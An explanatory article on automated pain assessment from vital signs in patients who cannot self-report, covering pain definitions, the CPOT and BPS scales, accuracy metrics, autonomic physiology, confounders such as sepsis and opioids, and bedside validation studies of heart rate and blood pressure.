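# Automated pain assessment from vital signs in patients who cannot self-report

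## Pain, nociception and patients who cannot report it

Automated pain assessment uses software to estimate whether a person is in pain, and how badly, from signals a machine can record. One branch uses heart rate, blood pressure, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and temperature, the vital signs that hospitals already monitor in their sickest patients. Developers intend it mainly for people who cannot self-report, meaning communicate their own pain through speech, gesture or a number from 0 to 10.

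In a hypothetical case, a man is in intensive care two days after abdominal surgery, on a ventilator and drowsy from a sedative. When nurses roll him onto his side to change the sheets, his heart rate rises from 82 to 104 beats a minute, then settles. The wound may have hurt, but he may also have been frightened or short of breath, or the breathing tube may have made him cough. Since he cannot say which, can the rise in heart rate, alone or combined with other signals by a program, substitute for what he would have reported?

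There is some reason to doubt that heart rate indicates pain. Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues (*Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients*, 2026) recorded heart rate at a Montreal hospital while staff suctioned secretions from patients' mouths and airways. It rose slightly but was unrelated to how much pain the patients reported. A wrong reading can do harm, since misinterpreted signals can lead to under-medication or over-medication, according to IASP's *pain assessment in the most vulnerable children*.

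### What pain is, and what nociception is

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". The 1979 definition ended with "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require speech. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the task force first tried "perceived as such damage", but dropped it after critics objected that it might also exclude newborns and people with severe intellectual disabilities. In a note to the final definition, the IASP states that inability to communicate "does not negate the possibility" of pain.

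The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, complained that the old definition confused being in pain with how an observer can tell that someone is in pain. Automated assessment is only meant to do the observer's job, and the definition offers little help with that. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the new wording prescribes a link between pain and tissue damage but also permits exceptions to it.

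Nociception is the nervous system's processing of a harmful stimulus. It usually comes before pain, but either can occur without the other. When a surgeon cuts the skin of a patient under general anaesthesia, nerves carry the signal and the heart may speed up, but the patient feels nothing. People also report pain for which doctors find no tissue damage, and the IASP holds that these reports should be respected. It concludes in another note, "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons."

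A program that estimates pain from a patient's pulse makes two inferences, one from the pulse to nociception and another from nociception to what the patient feels. It could detect nociception accurately and still be wrong about whether the patient feels pain. *Automated Assessment of Pain* describes this difficulty as epistemological, because nobody can measure the experience directly and almost every method relies on something measurable that accompanies it.

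### Who cannot report pain

*Pain* (2025), a guideline from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO), lists the groups of patients who cannot report their pain: infants and toddlers, people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, critically ill or unconscious patients, people with acute brain injury or stroke, older adults with advanced dementia, and people at the end of life. The reason they cannot report it differs between groups, as do the signs an observer can still see.

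Awake patients with a breathing tube cannot speak, but many can still nod, blink or point. Waydhas, Ull and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable in awake non-verbal intensive care*, studied 75 ventilated patients who could not make themselves understood by gestures, lip movements or alphabet boards. With an eye-tracking screen, these patients could rate their pain from 0 to 10. Sedation is a different obstacle because it dulls consciousness. Neuromuscular blocking drugs, which doctors give to stop a patient moving or fighting the ventilator, paralyse the muscles but do not reduce awareness or pain. If sedation is too light, a paralysed patient can be awake and in pain but unable to move.

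Newborns cannot report pain in words, and OpenAnesthesia's *pain assessment in neonates* describes the facial, motor and physiological responses of premature babies as similar to those of full-term babies but dampened. That difference alone might cause a heart-rate model built on full-term babies to classify a premature baby in pain as comfortable.

RNAO notes that most people with intellectual disabilities have intact sensation, but their outward reactions may be stronger or weaker than usual, depending partly on how well they can move and communicate. In people with dementia, new pain may appear as agitation or another change in behaviour. Nurses can still ask them about aching or soreness, and can use dedicated scales such as PAINAD for those who cannot answer. PAINAD scores breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and whether the person can be comforted, each from 0 to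 2, and *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* treats a total of 2 or more as probable pain. Brain injury changes how people express pain in other ways, and *Interrater Agreement between Bedside and Video Raters Using the CPOT-Neuro* uses a scale for these patients that includes tears and a flushed face.

The groups also differ in whether anyone can ever check a tool's output against the patient's own report. A sedated adult may wake and talk, and the ventilated patient with an eye tracker can answer immediately. A newborn cannot report pain, and a person with advanced dementia may never be able to again. Developers can compare their software with self-report only in people who can report their pain, unlike the patients it is for.

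### The order of assessment

*Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report* (Herr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current recommendations of the American Society for Pain Management Nursing. They are based on the premise that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists, so clinicians must gather several kinds of evidence, in an order the society calls the Hierarchy of Pain Assessment. RNAO, which refers its readers to these recommendations, gives a sequence for infants and for people with intellectual disabilities: considering possible causes of pain, attempting a self-report anyway, observing behaviour with a validated scale, and asking family or carers.

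For the man in intensive care, this means the nurse first considers his fresh wound, the tube and being turned, all of which commonly hurt. She then asks him to squeeze her hand if he is in pain. If he does not respond, she scores his behaviour and asks his wife whether he looks as he does when something hurts. RNAO advises giving little weight to changes in vital signs alone.

*Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* describes an earlier version of the hierarchy, which began with self-report and ended with an analgesic trial, meaning giving a painkiller to see whether the signs subside. This step is the closest to an experiment, but the result is hard to interpret because opioids also sedate and can slow the heart. A nurse would expect the patient to become calmer and his pulse to slow whether or not he had been in pain.

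Self-report is still highly valued because only the patient feels the pain, but it can be misleading. American Nurse (2020) warns that older adults may deny pain out of fear or stoicism.

### Scoring behaviour

The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) is a behavioural pain scale for intensive care. An observer watches the patient for a minute at rest, or for the length of a procedure, and scores four items from 0 to 2 each, for a total of 0 to 8. The descriptions below condense the scoring sheet in *Pain Assessment*, which London Health Sciences Centre in Ontario issues to its staff. The last column gives the man's scores while he is being turned.

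| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial expression | Relaxed | Frown, lowered brow, tightened eyelids | The same with eyes shut tight; may bite the tube | 2 |
| Body movement | None, or normal position | Slow, cautious movement; touches the painful site | Pulls at tubes, thrashes, tries to sit up | 1 |
| Ventilator compliance | Easy breathing, no alarms | Coughs; alarms stop by themselves | Fights the ventilator; frequent alarms | 1 |
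| Muscle tension (observer bends and straightens the arm) | No resistance | Resistance | Strong resistance; observer cannot complete the movement | 0 |

A ventilated patient who screws his eyes shut, reaches slowly towards his dressing and coughs once, but whose arm is loose, scores a total of 4. For patients without a breathing tube, vocal sounds replace the ventilator item, with 1 point for sighing or moaning and 2 for crying out or sobbing.

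Shahiri and colleagues treat a CPOT score of 3 or more as a sign of pain, while *The Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for Families (CPOT-Fam)* uses 2 or more. A patient who scores 2 for frowning and coughing is therefore classed as in pain only under the lower threshold. The choice of threshold matters a good deal when developers use CPOT scores to label training data.

The Behavioral Pain Scale (BPS) is the other widely used instrument. It has three items (face, upper limbs and ventilator compliance), each scored from 1 to 4, so the total ranges from 3 (no signs of pain) to 12.

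Both scales depend on the patient being able to move. Intensive care staff grade sedation on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from −5 (unarousable) through 0 (alert and calm) to +4 (combative). Patients respond to voice at −3 but not at −4 or −5. In *Pain Assessment with the BPS and CCPOT Behavioral Pain Scales*, Wojnar-Gruszka, Sega and colleagues (2022) made 1,005 measurements on 81 ventilated patients in Kraków, most of them deeply sedated. Scores rose during suctioning, dressing changes and repositioning, and the researchers concluded that both scales remain useful under deep sedation. But CPOT scores during a procedure were on average 0.36 points higher for each RASS step towards wakefulness. The difference between −5 and −1 is therefore about 1.4 points, nearly half the cutoff score of 3.

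The deeply sedated patients may have felt less pain, since all were receiving painkillers, or they may have felt as much and shown it less. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a low score under deep sedation is much less informative than a high one. According to the LHSC sheet, a patient who does not move at all may still be in pain.

Behavioral pain scales do not work in paralyzed patients. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients* rules out CPOT for patients on neuromuscular blocking drugs, and *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* reports that the BPS is unreliable in paralysis from any cause. Clinicians then have little besides the bedside monitor for assessing pain, even though guidelines reject individual vital signs as measures of it.

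Behaviour can also mislead in patients who are awake. The 75 people with the eye tracker rated their pain at rest at 3.95 out of 10 on average. Their mean BPS score was 3.25, barely above the minimum, and the two measures did not correlate (r = −0.14). A second self-report question agreed well with the first (r = 0.78), which suggests that the patients understood the questions. The study came from a single centre, 61% of the patients had spinal cord injuries, and Waydhas and colleagues tested nobody during a painful procedure. BPS scores bunched so near the minimum could hardly have correlated with anything. But the low scores are still a practical problem, because patients in moderate pain lay quietly and looked comfortable.

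### How to read accuracy figures

Researchers judge a new tool against a reference standard, the measure they treat as the truth. This table uses invented numbers for 200 assessments of ventilated patients who can nod or point, so each assessment is assigned to a column based on the patient's self-report.

| | In pain | Not in pain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool flags pain | 40 | 30 | 70 |
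| Tool does not flag pain | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of painful cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of painless cases that it does not flag, here 120 of 150, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are painful, here 40 of 70, or 57%.

Positive predictive value falls when pain is rare. If only 10 of the 200 assessments were of patients in pain, the same tool would flag 8 of them and 38 of the other 190, so 17% of its alarms would be right. A pain rate this low is plausible for patients at rest. In Kraków, observers saw signs of pain in fewer than 5% of measurements before a procedure and in about a third of those during one. A tool that looks useful during suctioning could therefore produce mostly false alarms overnight.

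Most programs give a score and let the user set the threshold for pain. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and increases specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold chosen. It is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen painful case higher than a randomly chosen painless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Like sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC does not account for how common pain is, so when pain is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its AUROC is good.

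All these figures depend on who judges whether the patient is in pain. When patients cannot self-report, researchers commonly use CPOT, which has errors of its own. Earlier adult studies cited in the paediatric validation paper found sensitivities of 67% to 93%, specificities of 46% to 90% and AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91. *Validation Testing of the European Portuguese Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool* tested CPOT against self-report in a study of 110 patients and found a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 80%. Agreement between its two raters was almost perfect at rest but only fair to moderate during painful procedures, whereas earlier adult studies found the weakest agreement at rest.

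Software that reproduced CPOT exactly would score 100% on every measure when tested against CPOT. At the Portuguese sensitivity, it would also miss 29 of every 100 painful episodes, and its published accuracy would not show this.

### What the automated tools record

Some programs use ordinary vital signs, often together with other entries in the hospital record. They need no new equipment, and a hospital could in principle run them on every monitored bed. Nociception monitors add their own sensors and compute a nociception index, a number meant to track the body's response to harmful stimuli. The Nociception Level (NOL), for instance, combines pulse, skin conductance and temperature signals from a finger probe into a value from 0 to 100.

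Camera-based systems analyse the face or body instead, automating the observer's part of a behavioural scale. *ASPMN 2024 Position Statement* (Herr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) discloses that its co-author Renee Manworren holds a National Science Foundation grant to build a monitor that codes newborns' facial expressions. Such a monitor would not work for patients on neuromuscular blocking drugs, because they cannot move their faces.

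## Why pain changes heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, and what else does

A drug that paralyses the face does not stop the heart from speeding up. Heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and pupil size depend on the autonomic nervous system, which works without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch speeds the heart, narrows blood vessels, causes sweating and widens the pupils. Its parasympathetic branch slows the heart, mainly through the vagus nerve, and narrows the pupils. Harmful stimuli affect both branches, but so do infection, fear and many of the drugs given in intensive care.

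### From the wound to the heart

*Chronic Pain-Associated Cardiovascular Disease* (Reynolds and Minic, 2023) describes how pain signals reach the brain. Heat, pressure or irritant chemicals activate nociceptors, the endings of thin nerve fibres that detect harmful stimuli. These fibres run to the dorsal horn, at the back of the spinal cord, where they connect with neurons that carry the signal up to the brain. Part of the signal passes through the thalamus to the cortex, which allows the person to feel and locate the pain, and part goes to the brainstem, which produces most of the pain-related changes seen on a bedside monitor.

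In the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, a cluster of neurons called the nucleus of the solitary tract combines the pain signal with information from the heart and blood vessels. Another cluster, the rostral ventrolateral medulla (RVLM), drives the sympathetic neurons in the spinal cord. When it becomes more active, they fire faster, and other neurons outside the cord carry the signal to the heart and vessel walls. Sympathetic neurons also connect directly to the adrenal glands, which release adrenaline into the blood. This whole pathway is called the somatosympathetic reflex.

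Physiologists disagree about whether this reflex requires felt pain. De Felice, das Neves and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomic cardiovascular mechanisms linked to stress in dental practice* that it can occur without any contribution from the brain above the medulla. Surgical patients under anaesthesia also breathe faster in response to harmful stimuli (*The Importance of Respiratory Rate Monitoring*). But Burton, Fazalbhoy and Macefield (2016) conclude in *Sympathetic Responses to Noxious Stimulation of Muscle and Skin* that in people who are awake, the response depends on perceiving the pain. Their group injected concentrated salt solution, which normally hurts, into the paralysed legs of people with spinal cord injuries. The volunteers felt nothing and showed no autonomic response.

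But a spinal injury cuts the paths to both the medulla and the cortex, so it would also have abolished a pure brainstem reflex. Other people with high spinal injuries do respond to stimuli they cannot feel. *Differential cardiovascular responses to cutaneous afferent subtypes* describes autonomic dysreflexia, in which a harmful stimulus below the injury raises blood pressure to life-threatening levels.

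*Pupil dilation evoked by painful electrical stimulation is abolished during pain inhibition* provides better evidence that perception plays a role. Painful shocks widened volunteers' pupils. Distraction reduced the pain and abolished the widening, but did not change a muscle reflex that runs through the spinal cord. At least one autonomic response can therefore follow what an awake person feels, although similar responses occur in anaesthetised people who feel nothing. In a lightly sedated patient, such a response could occur with or without felt pain.

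Neuromuscular blocking drugs paralyse patients but leave this pathway almost intact. They act at the junction between motor nerves and skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the face and limbs. The heart, vessel walls, sweat glands and iris respond to autonomic nerves through other receptors, which most of these drugs largely spare. A paralysed patient's pulse can therefore still rise when a nurse suctions his airway. Breathing is the exception, because the diaphragm is skeletal muscle. However, *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automatic Pain Assessment in the ICU* (Cascella, 2025) describes a retrospective study of paralysed patients in which heart rate and blood pressure did not reliably detect harmful procedures.

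### How each signal changes, and how fast

The pupil reacts first, widening within half a second to a second of a painful shock. *Assessing signs of central sensitization* reports that the widening peaks one to two seconds after a pinprick. According to *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain*, harmful stimuli activate the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that increases sympathetic output to the iris and inhibits parasympathetic output. Under general anaesthesia, the pupil widens mainly because parasympathetic output is inhibited, as *Pupillometry as a Novel Tool for Pain Monitoring* explains.

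Sweating changes more slowly. Sensors detect it as a rise in skin conductance. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, a decision-making experiment that used electric shocks, estimates that skin conductance takes about eight seconds to recover.

Heart rate and blood pressure change over seconds to minutes. Chaudhry, Coovadia and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in the relationship between pain and autonomic outflow*, had 18 young adults hold a hand in water at about 4°C for six minutes. Both rose in the first minute and were higher still at two minutes, then their averages stayed fairly constant.

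Pain makes breathing faster, deeper or both. Stress hormones mainly make it deeper, while fear and discomfort mainly make it faster. Expecting pain is enough to raise the breathing rate.

The remaining signal comes from the light sensor that clips to a finger to measure oxygen saturation. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the fingertip, and the size of that pulse, called the pulse-wave amplitude, shrinks when sympathetic nerves narrow the vessels. *Photoplethysmography upon cold stress* (Fleischhauer, Bruhn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ten studies of cold stimuli. In one study of 12 men, the amplitude fell by 70% at the finger but 10% at the earlobe, so a program trained on finger signals may fail on a patient whose sensor is on the ear. The direction of the response can also vary. After a brief painful injection, skin blood flow fell in the men Burton and colleagues tested and rose in the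 women.

A hospital record that stores heart rate once an hour will miss most of these changes. Researchers have also studied ordinary vital signs less than signals from special sensors. In *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain*, Camacho-Navas, Li and colleagues (2026) found 89 studies. The electrocardiogram was used in 36 and skin conductance in 33, but blood pressure and respiration were used in only four each. Their search terms did not target every signal, so the true gap may be smaller.

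### Why the response fades while pain continues

When blood pressure rises, stretch receptors in the aorta and the neck arteries fire faster. The medulla responds by damping activity in the rostral ventrolateral medulla (RVLM) and slowing the heart through the vagus nerve. This loop, the baroreflex, normally holds blood pressure steady. Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest it may explain why, in many cold-water experiments, heart rate climbs and soon falls back while blood pressure stays high, even though the volunteers' hands are still in the water and still hurt. In the six-minute experiment, however, the average heart rate did not fall back.

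Part of the early response also seems to be a reaction to change. Burton's group infused salt solution into volunteers' shin muscles for 45 minutes, adjusting the flow to keep the pain at 5 or 6 out of 10. The pain lasted about an hour. Sympathetic nerves to the skin fired in a burst that began slightly before the volunteers felt pain, then fell quiet for a long period, so a monitor that relied on sweating would have missed most of that hour. The researchers interpret the burst as an alerting response to the change from no pain to pain.

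Repetition also weakens the response. In the control condition of *Priming of the autonomic nervous system after an experimental human pain model*, the average sweat response to a pinprick fell from 1.1 to 0.7 microsiemens between two rounds of testing, even though the researchers had matched the pain ratings.

During the hour of muscle pain, heart rate and blood pressure rose and stayed up in about half the volunteers, while in the other half both fell and stayed down for as long as the pain lasted. In repeat tests 3 to 27 weeks later, most people responded in the same direction as before. A study of 50 volunteers found no difference between those whose readings rose and those whose readings fell in resting heart rate, resting blood pressure, age, sex or body-mass index, and a later study of 66 found none in anxiety. None of these measures could therefore be used to predict which way a person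 would respond.

The physician Thomas Lewis noticed that pain from the skin quickens the pulse, while pain from deeper tissue can slow it. *The non-haemorrhagic vagal response to trauma* describes a possible route for this slowing, through a part of the midbrain that receives signals from stretched or swollen organs and increases vagal output to the heart. A program that treats only a rising pulse as a sign of pain would miss patients whose pulse slows. These could well include people with abdominal wounds, though results from volunteers with an aching shin are weak evidence about surgical patients.

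The man in intensive care whose pulse rose from 82 to 104 and then settled may have stopped hurting once he was on his side. He may equally have still been in pain, and his pulse fell because his baroreflex slowed his heart or the alerting response passed. Pulse can also stay high after pain stops, because stress hormones remain in the blood. Gélinas (2025), in *Validation of the Nociception Level Index for the Detection of Nociception*, allows 15 minutes after each procedure for these hormones to clear before taking a resting measurement.

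### What else raises the signals, and what hides them

Fear affects the heart through some of the same neurons as pain. De Felice and colleagues describe how the insula and amygdala, brain regions involved in emotion, act through the hypothalamus on the RVLM and a neighbouring group of neurons in the medulla. In one study they review, heart rate rose markedly in people with a dental phobia while they watched videos. In another, 17 of 40 older patients had irregular heart rhythms during a visit for oral surgery, and these were more frequent before the anaesthetic than after it. Ventilated patients who wake unable to speak have at least as much reason to be afraid as these dental patients.

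Illness changes these vital signs through other mechanisms. Fever makes the heart's natural pacemaker fire faster. Sepsis, the body's harmful response to an infection, can lower blood pressure by widening the blood vessels. Blood loss also lowers blood pressure, and in both cases the baroreflex responds by speeding up the heart. Low oxygen stimulates sensors in the neck arteries that quicken breathing and usually the pulse.

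Opioid withdrawal is harder to separate from pain. When staff reduce an opioid after days of infusion, the patient may sweat, breathe fast and become agitated, with wide pupils and a fast heart rate. Abruptly blocking opioids with an antidote such as naloxone can provoke marked sympathetic activation, according to *Sedation Strategies, Drugs, and Protocols Used in Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation*. More opioid calms both withdrawal and pain, so a good response to a dose does not show which one the patient had.

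Combining signals helps distinguish pain from some of these other causes. Sudden pain usually raises both heart rate and blood pressure, whereas sepsis tends to raise heart rate and lower blood pressure. The size of a response may also help. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* cites experiments in which heat, cold and pressure raised healthy people's skin conductance more than noise or unpleasant pictures did. But this difference may not hold for stressors more severe than a loud noise in a laboratory, such as breathlessness on a ventilator.

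Other conditions suppress the response to pain. Beta-blockers, common heart drugs, block part of the sympathetic effect on the heart. In rodents under stress, the beta-blocker atenolol moderately reduced the rise in heart rate but did not affect the initial jump in blood pressure. A pacemaker may hold the heart at a set rate. *Significant Bradycardia in Critically Ill Patients Receiving Dexmedetomidine and Fentanyl* explains that dexmedetomidine, a sedative, inhibits the sympathetic system and slows the heart. Nurses adjust the dose of vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, to keep blood pressure at a target, so if pain raises the pressure, they may lower the dose and remove this sign of pain.

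Many entries in the table's last column come from Cascella's review and from the list of patients whom Gélinas excludes.

| Signal | Usual change with sudden pain | Same change without pain | What hides or distorts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate | Rises | Fever, sepsis, blood loss, low oxygen, anxiety, agitation, drug withdrawal | Beta-blockers, pacemaker, arrhythmia, deep sedation, opioids, autonomic or brain injury |
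| Blood pressure | Rises | Anxiety, agitation, drug withdrawal, a higher vasopressor dose | Sepsis, blood loss, vasopressors under adjustment, deep sedation, opioids, autonomic injury |
| Breathing | Faster, deeper or both | Fever, sepsis, blood loss, low oxygen, anxiety, agitation, drug withdrawal | A ventilator that fixes the rate, paralysis, opioids, deep sedation, brainstem injury |
| Pulse-wave amplitude at the finger | Falls | Blood loss, cold, anxiety, vasopressors | Shock, vessels already narrowed by vasopressors, swollen hands, arrhythmia |
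| Sweating (skin conductance) | Rises | Fever, anxiety, agitation, drug withdrawal, a warm room | Nerve damage, poor blood flow, sedatives, vasopressors, drugs that block sweating |
| Pupil size | Widens | Dim light, anxiety, drug withdrawal | Opioids, brain injury, bright light |

Gélinas excludes people with uncontrolled arrhythmias, paced rhythms, severe arm swelling, agitation, or shock that requires more than 14 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. These exclusions are reasonable for testing whether a sensor works at all, but even a good result would not apply to many of the sickest patients, for whom staff have the fewest other ways to assess pain.

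### Why a calmer signal after an opioid proves little

Suppose the nurse gives the man fentanyl after turning him. Five minutes later, about when the drug's painkilling effect peaks, his pulse has dropped from 104 to 84 and his breathing from 24 to 14 breaths a minute. He may be comfortable, but the drug's other effects could also explain the change, as in any analgesic trial. His pulse and breathing would probably have slowed somewhat even if the dose had been too small to relieve his pain.

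The opioids fentanyl and remifentanil increase vagal activity, which slows the heart. *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure* lists several ways opioids may lower blood pressure, including weaker sympathetic output to the blood vessels. Morphine also releases histamine, which widens the vessels, while fentanyl releases little or none. Blood pressure could therefore differ depending on the drug given, even when the pain relief is the same.

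Opioids slow breathing by acting on the brainstem neurons that generate its rhythm. *Advances in attenuating opioid-induced respiratory depression* reports that injecting opioids into one group of these neurons, the pre-Bötzinger complex, slowed breathing in rats, and that injecting naloxone there partly reversed the effect of remifentanil in rabbits. Zoccal (2026) writes in *Pain relief but respiratory depression* that breathing becomes slow, irregular and shallow in an overdose and may stop. A program that treats slow breathing as a sign of comfort would classify a patient in this condition as free of pain, even though their breathing might be about to stop.

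Opioids also affect the pupil. In *The effect of opioids on the light-off pupillary reflex*, remifentanil almost abolished the normal widening of the pupil when a light goes out, a reflex that doesn't involve pain, at concentrations that also depressed breathing. If the pupil of a patient on opioids barely moves during suctioning, this may reflect only the drug's action on the brainstem.

Heart rate and blood pressure can even rise after an opioid dose. *Effects of Intravenous Bolus Injection of Fentanyl on Phrenic Nerve Activity* describes paralysed, ventilated rats in which fentanyl stopped activity in the nerve to the diaphragm for about six minutes. Heart rate dipped briefly, then rose along with blood pressure. The researchers had cut the rats' vagus nerves, which removes one of the ways opioids slow the heart, so patients may respond differently. But a ventilator would also hide a patient's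 loss of breathing drive, and a program might classify a faster pulse as pain.

Developers face the same problem when they label training data, because only patients' own reports could separate an opioid's pain relief from its side effects. If developers count every fall in heart rate after a dose as pain relief, their program will be trained to detect the drug's side effects as well as its benefit.

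### The same rise in two patients

Bayes' rule gives the probability of pain after a sign has appeared. It combines how likely pain was beforehand with how often the sign occurs in people with and without pain:

P(pain | rise) = P(rise | pain) × P(pain) ÷ [P(rise | pain) × P(pain) + P(rise | no pain) × P(no pain)]

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rise in heart rate of at least 20 beats a minute is treated as a sign of pain in two patients. One is having his airway suctioned, which often hurts. The other is lying still with sepsis, and his heart rate rises and falls with his temperature and blood pressure.

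| | During suctioning | At rest with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of pain before the rise | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a rise if in pain | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a rise if not in pain | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of pain after the rise | 75% | 14% |

In 100 assessments during suctioning, 50 patients are in pain, and heart rate rises in 30 of them. It also rises in 10 of the 50 who are not in pain, because they cough or are startled. Pain is therefore present in 30 of 40 rises, or 75%. In 100 assessments of resting patients with sepsis, heart rate rises in 6 of the 10 who are in pain and 36 of the 90 who are not, so pain is present in 6 of 42 rises, or 14%. A program that received only the heart rate would have to give the same answer for a patient being suctioned and a resting patient with sepsis if their heart rates were the same.

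The patients differ in that pain was less likely in the man with sepsis, and his illness causes more rises even without pain. If suctioning his airway increased the chance of pain to 50% and the other figures stayed the same, a rise would mean a 60% probability of pain.

A steady pulse is also weak evidence that a patient is not in pain. Of the 100 patients having suctioning, 60 show no rise in heart rate, and 20 of those 60 (33%) are in pain. If all 100 took beta-blockers, the chance of a rise might fall to 20% for patients in pain and 10% for the others. Then 85 would show no rise, and 40 of those 85 (47%) would be in pain, close to the initial estimate of 50%.

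## Bedside studies comparing vital signs with reported and observed pain

The percentages in those examples were invented. Researchers get real ones by recording intensive care patients' vital signs during routine care that causes pain, so they do not have to cause any themselves. *Assessing Pain in Critically Ill Adults* (2018), a practice alert from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN), reports that more than half of intensive care patients have significant pain during procedures such as turning and airway suctioning.

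In most of these studies, a researcher records the vital signs at rest, during a procedure known to hurt, and again 15 or 20 minutes later, then does the same around a harmless procedure, usually the inflation of a blood pressure cuff. Each time, patients who are awake report their pain by nodding or pointing to a scale, and an observer scores behaviour.

Researchers then apply two tests. A vital sign passes discriminant validation if it changes more during the painful procedure than during the harmless one, and it passes criterion validation if it changes in line with the pain patients report. If every patient's heart rate rose by seven beats a minute on being turned, whether or not the turning hurt, heart rate would easily pass the first test but fail the second. It also wouldn't help the nurse turning the patient to tell whether the turning hurts.

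### Turning, suctioning and a blood pressure cuff

Gélinas and Johnston (2007), in *Pain Assessment in the Critically Ill Ventilated Adult*, applied both tests to 55 ventilated patients in Montreal, 30 conscious and 25 unconscious. The table gives the averages for the whole group.

| | Rest | Turning | Change | Rest | Cuff inflation | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | 84.6 | 94.8 | +10.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 | +2.8 |
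| Heart rate (beats/min) | 87.3 | 94.2 | +6.8 | 87.2 | 88.6 | +1.4 |
| Respiratory rate (breaths/min) | 19.8 | 25.7 | +5.8 | 19.2 | 20.2 | +1.0 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 97.5 | 95.3 | −2.2 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| CPOT (0 to 8) | 0.4 | 3.0 | +2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

Every vital sign passed the first test, but the changes were small compared with the differences between patients. Resting heart rate had a standard deviation of 18 beats a minute, so a patient lying undisturbed could easily have a heart rate of 94.

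None of the vital signs passed the second test. During turning, 18 of the 30 conscious patients indicated that they were in pain and 12 that they were not. The CPOT score helped predict their answers, but no vital sign did. The researchers also looked for correlations with pain intensity, but only nine patients managed to rate their pain with a number during turning. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The CPOT correlation was just above that, at 0.71, but a moderate correlation between a vital sign and pain would have been too low. The yes-or-no comparison is better evidence against vital signs, although 30 patients is still a small group.

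Unconscious patients scored lower on CPOT during turning than conscious ones (2.2 against 3.7), but their vital signs changed by similar amounts. This could mean that vital signs are more useful than behaviour under sedation, which seems to suppress behaviour more than it suppresses a rise in pulse. It could also mean that vital signs follow nociception, or just the effort of being moved, and have little to do with what the patient feels.

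Comparing turning with cuff inflation is also a rather easy test of vital signs, because turning wakes patients, shifts their blood and tugs on their tubes, while cuff inflation does none of this. *Can Fluctuations in Vital Signs Be Used for Pain Assessment* (Arbour, Choinière and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 44 intensive care patients that used eye care as the harmless procedure. Heart rate and blood pressure rose about as much during eye care as during turning.

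*Assessing pain in critically ill sedated patients* (Payen, Bru and colleagues, 2001), an early study without self-report, introduced the Behavioral Pain Scale in 269 assessments of 30 heavily sedated, ventilated patients. It compared painful procedures (suctioning and moving the patient) with harmless ones (putting on compression stockings and changing the dressing over a central venous catheter). Behavioural scores rose from 3.1 to 4.9 during the painful procedures and from 3.0 to 3.5 during the harmless ones. Heart rate and mean arterial pressure also rose significantly more during the painful procedures, according to a summary of the study by Arbour and colleagues.

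The result is often cited in favour of vital signs. It shows that the vital signs of deeply sedated patients can respond differently to suctioning and to a stocking, but it cannot show that the patients felt pain, or that those with the largest rises felt the most. Later studies did not always reproduce the result. In one group of 48 patients recovering from heart surgery, blood pressure did not rise significantly during turning and suctioning.

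### The same patients unconscious, awake and off the ventilator

Studying heart surgery patients partly avoids this problem, because most arrive in intensive care unconscious and wake within hours. Arbour and Gélinas (2010), in *Are vital signs valid indicators for the assessment of pain*, followed 105 patients at a Canadian cardiology centre through three periods: unconscious on the ventilator, conscious on the ventilator, and after removal of the breathing tube. In each period, they took measurements at rest, during a painful procedure and 20 minutes afterwards. They recorded mean arterial pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and end-tidal carbon dioxide (the concentration at the end of a breath out), and asked the patients about pain once they were conscious.

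*Validation of the critical-care pain observation tool in adult patients* (2006) describes what appears to be the same group, with 33 patients assessed while unconscious, 99 while awake on the ventilator and all 105 after the tube came out. The unconscious period therefore has the least data, although it matters most for patients who cannot self-report.

Most of the vital signs changed significantly during the painful procedure. Heart rate, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation were also associated with self-reported pain, but the associations depended on whether the patient was still on the ventilator. Arbour and colleagues report correlations for two of these associations, 0.69 between pain intensity and the change in heart rate and −0.20 for oxygen saturation. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation in common with pain intensity, which is 48% for heart rate and 4% for saturation.

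The figure for heart rate is the best result for any vital sign in this group of studies, but the Montreal study of 55 patients found no such relationship. The association also changes when the breathing tube comes out, which makes it hard to build a program on, since developers can collect self-reports most easily after that point.

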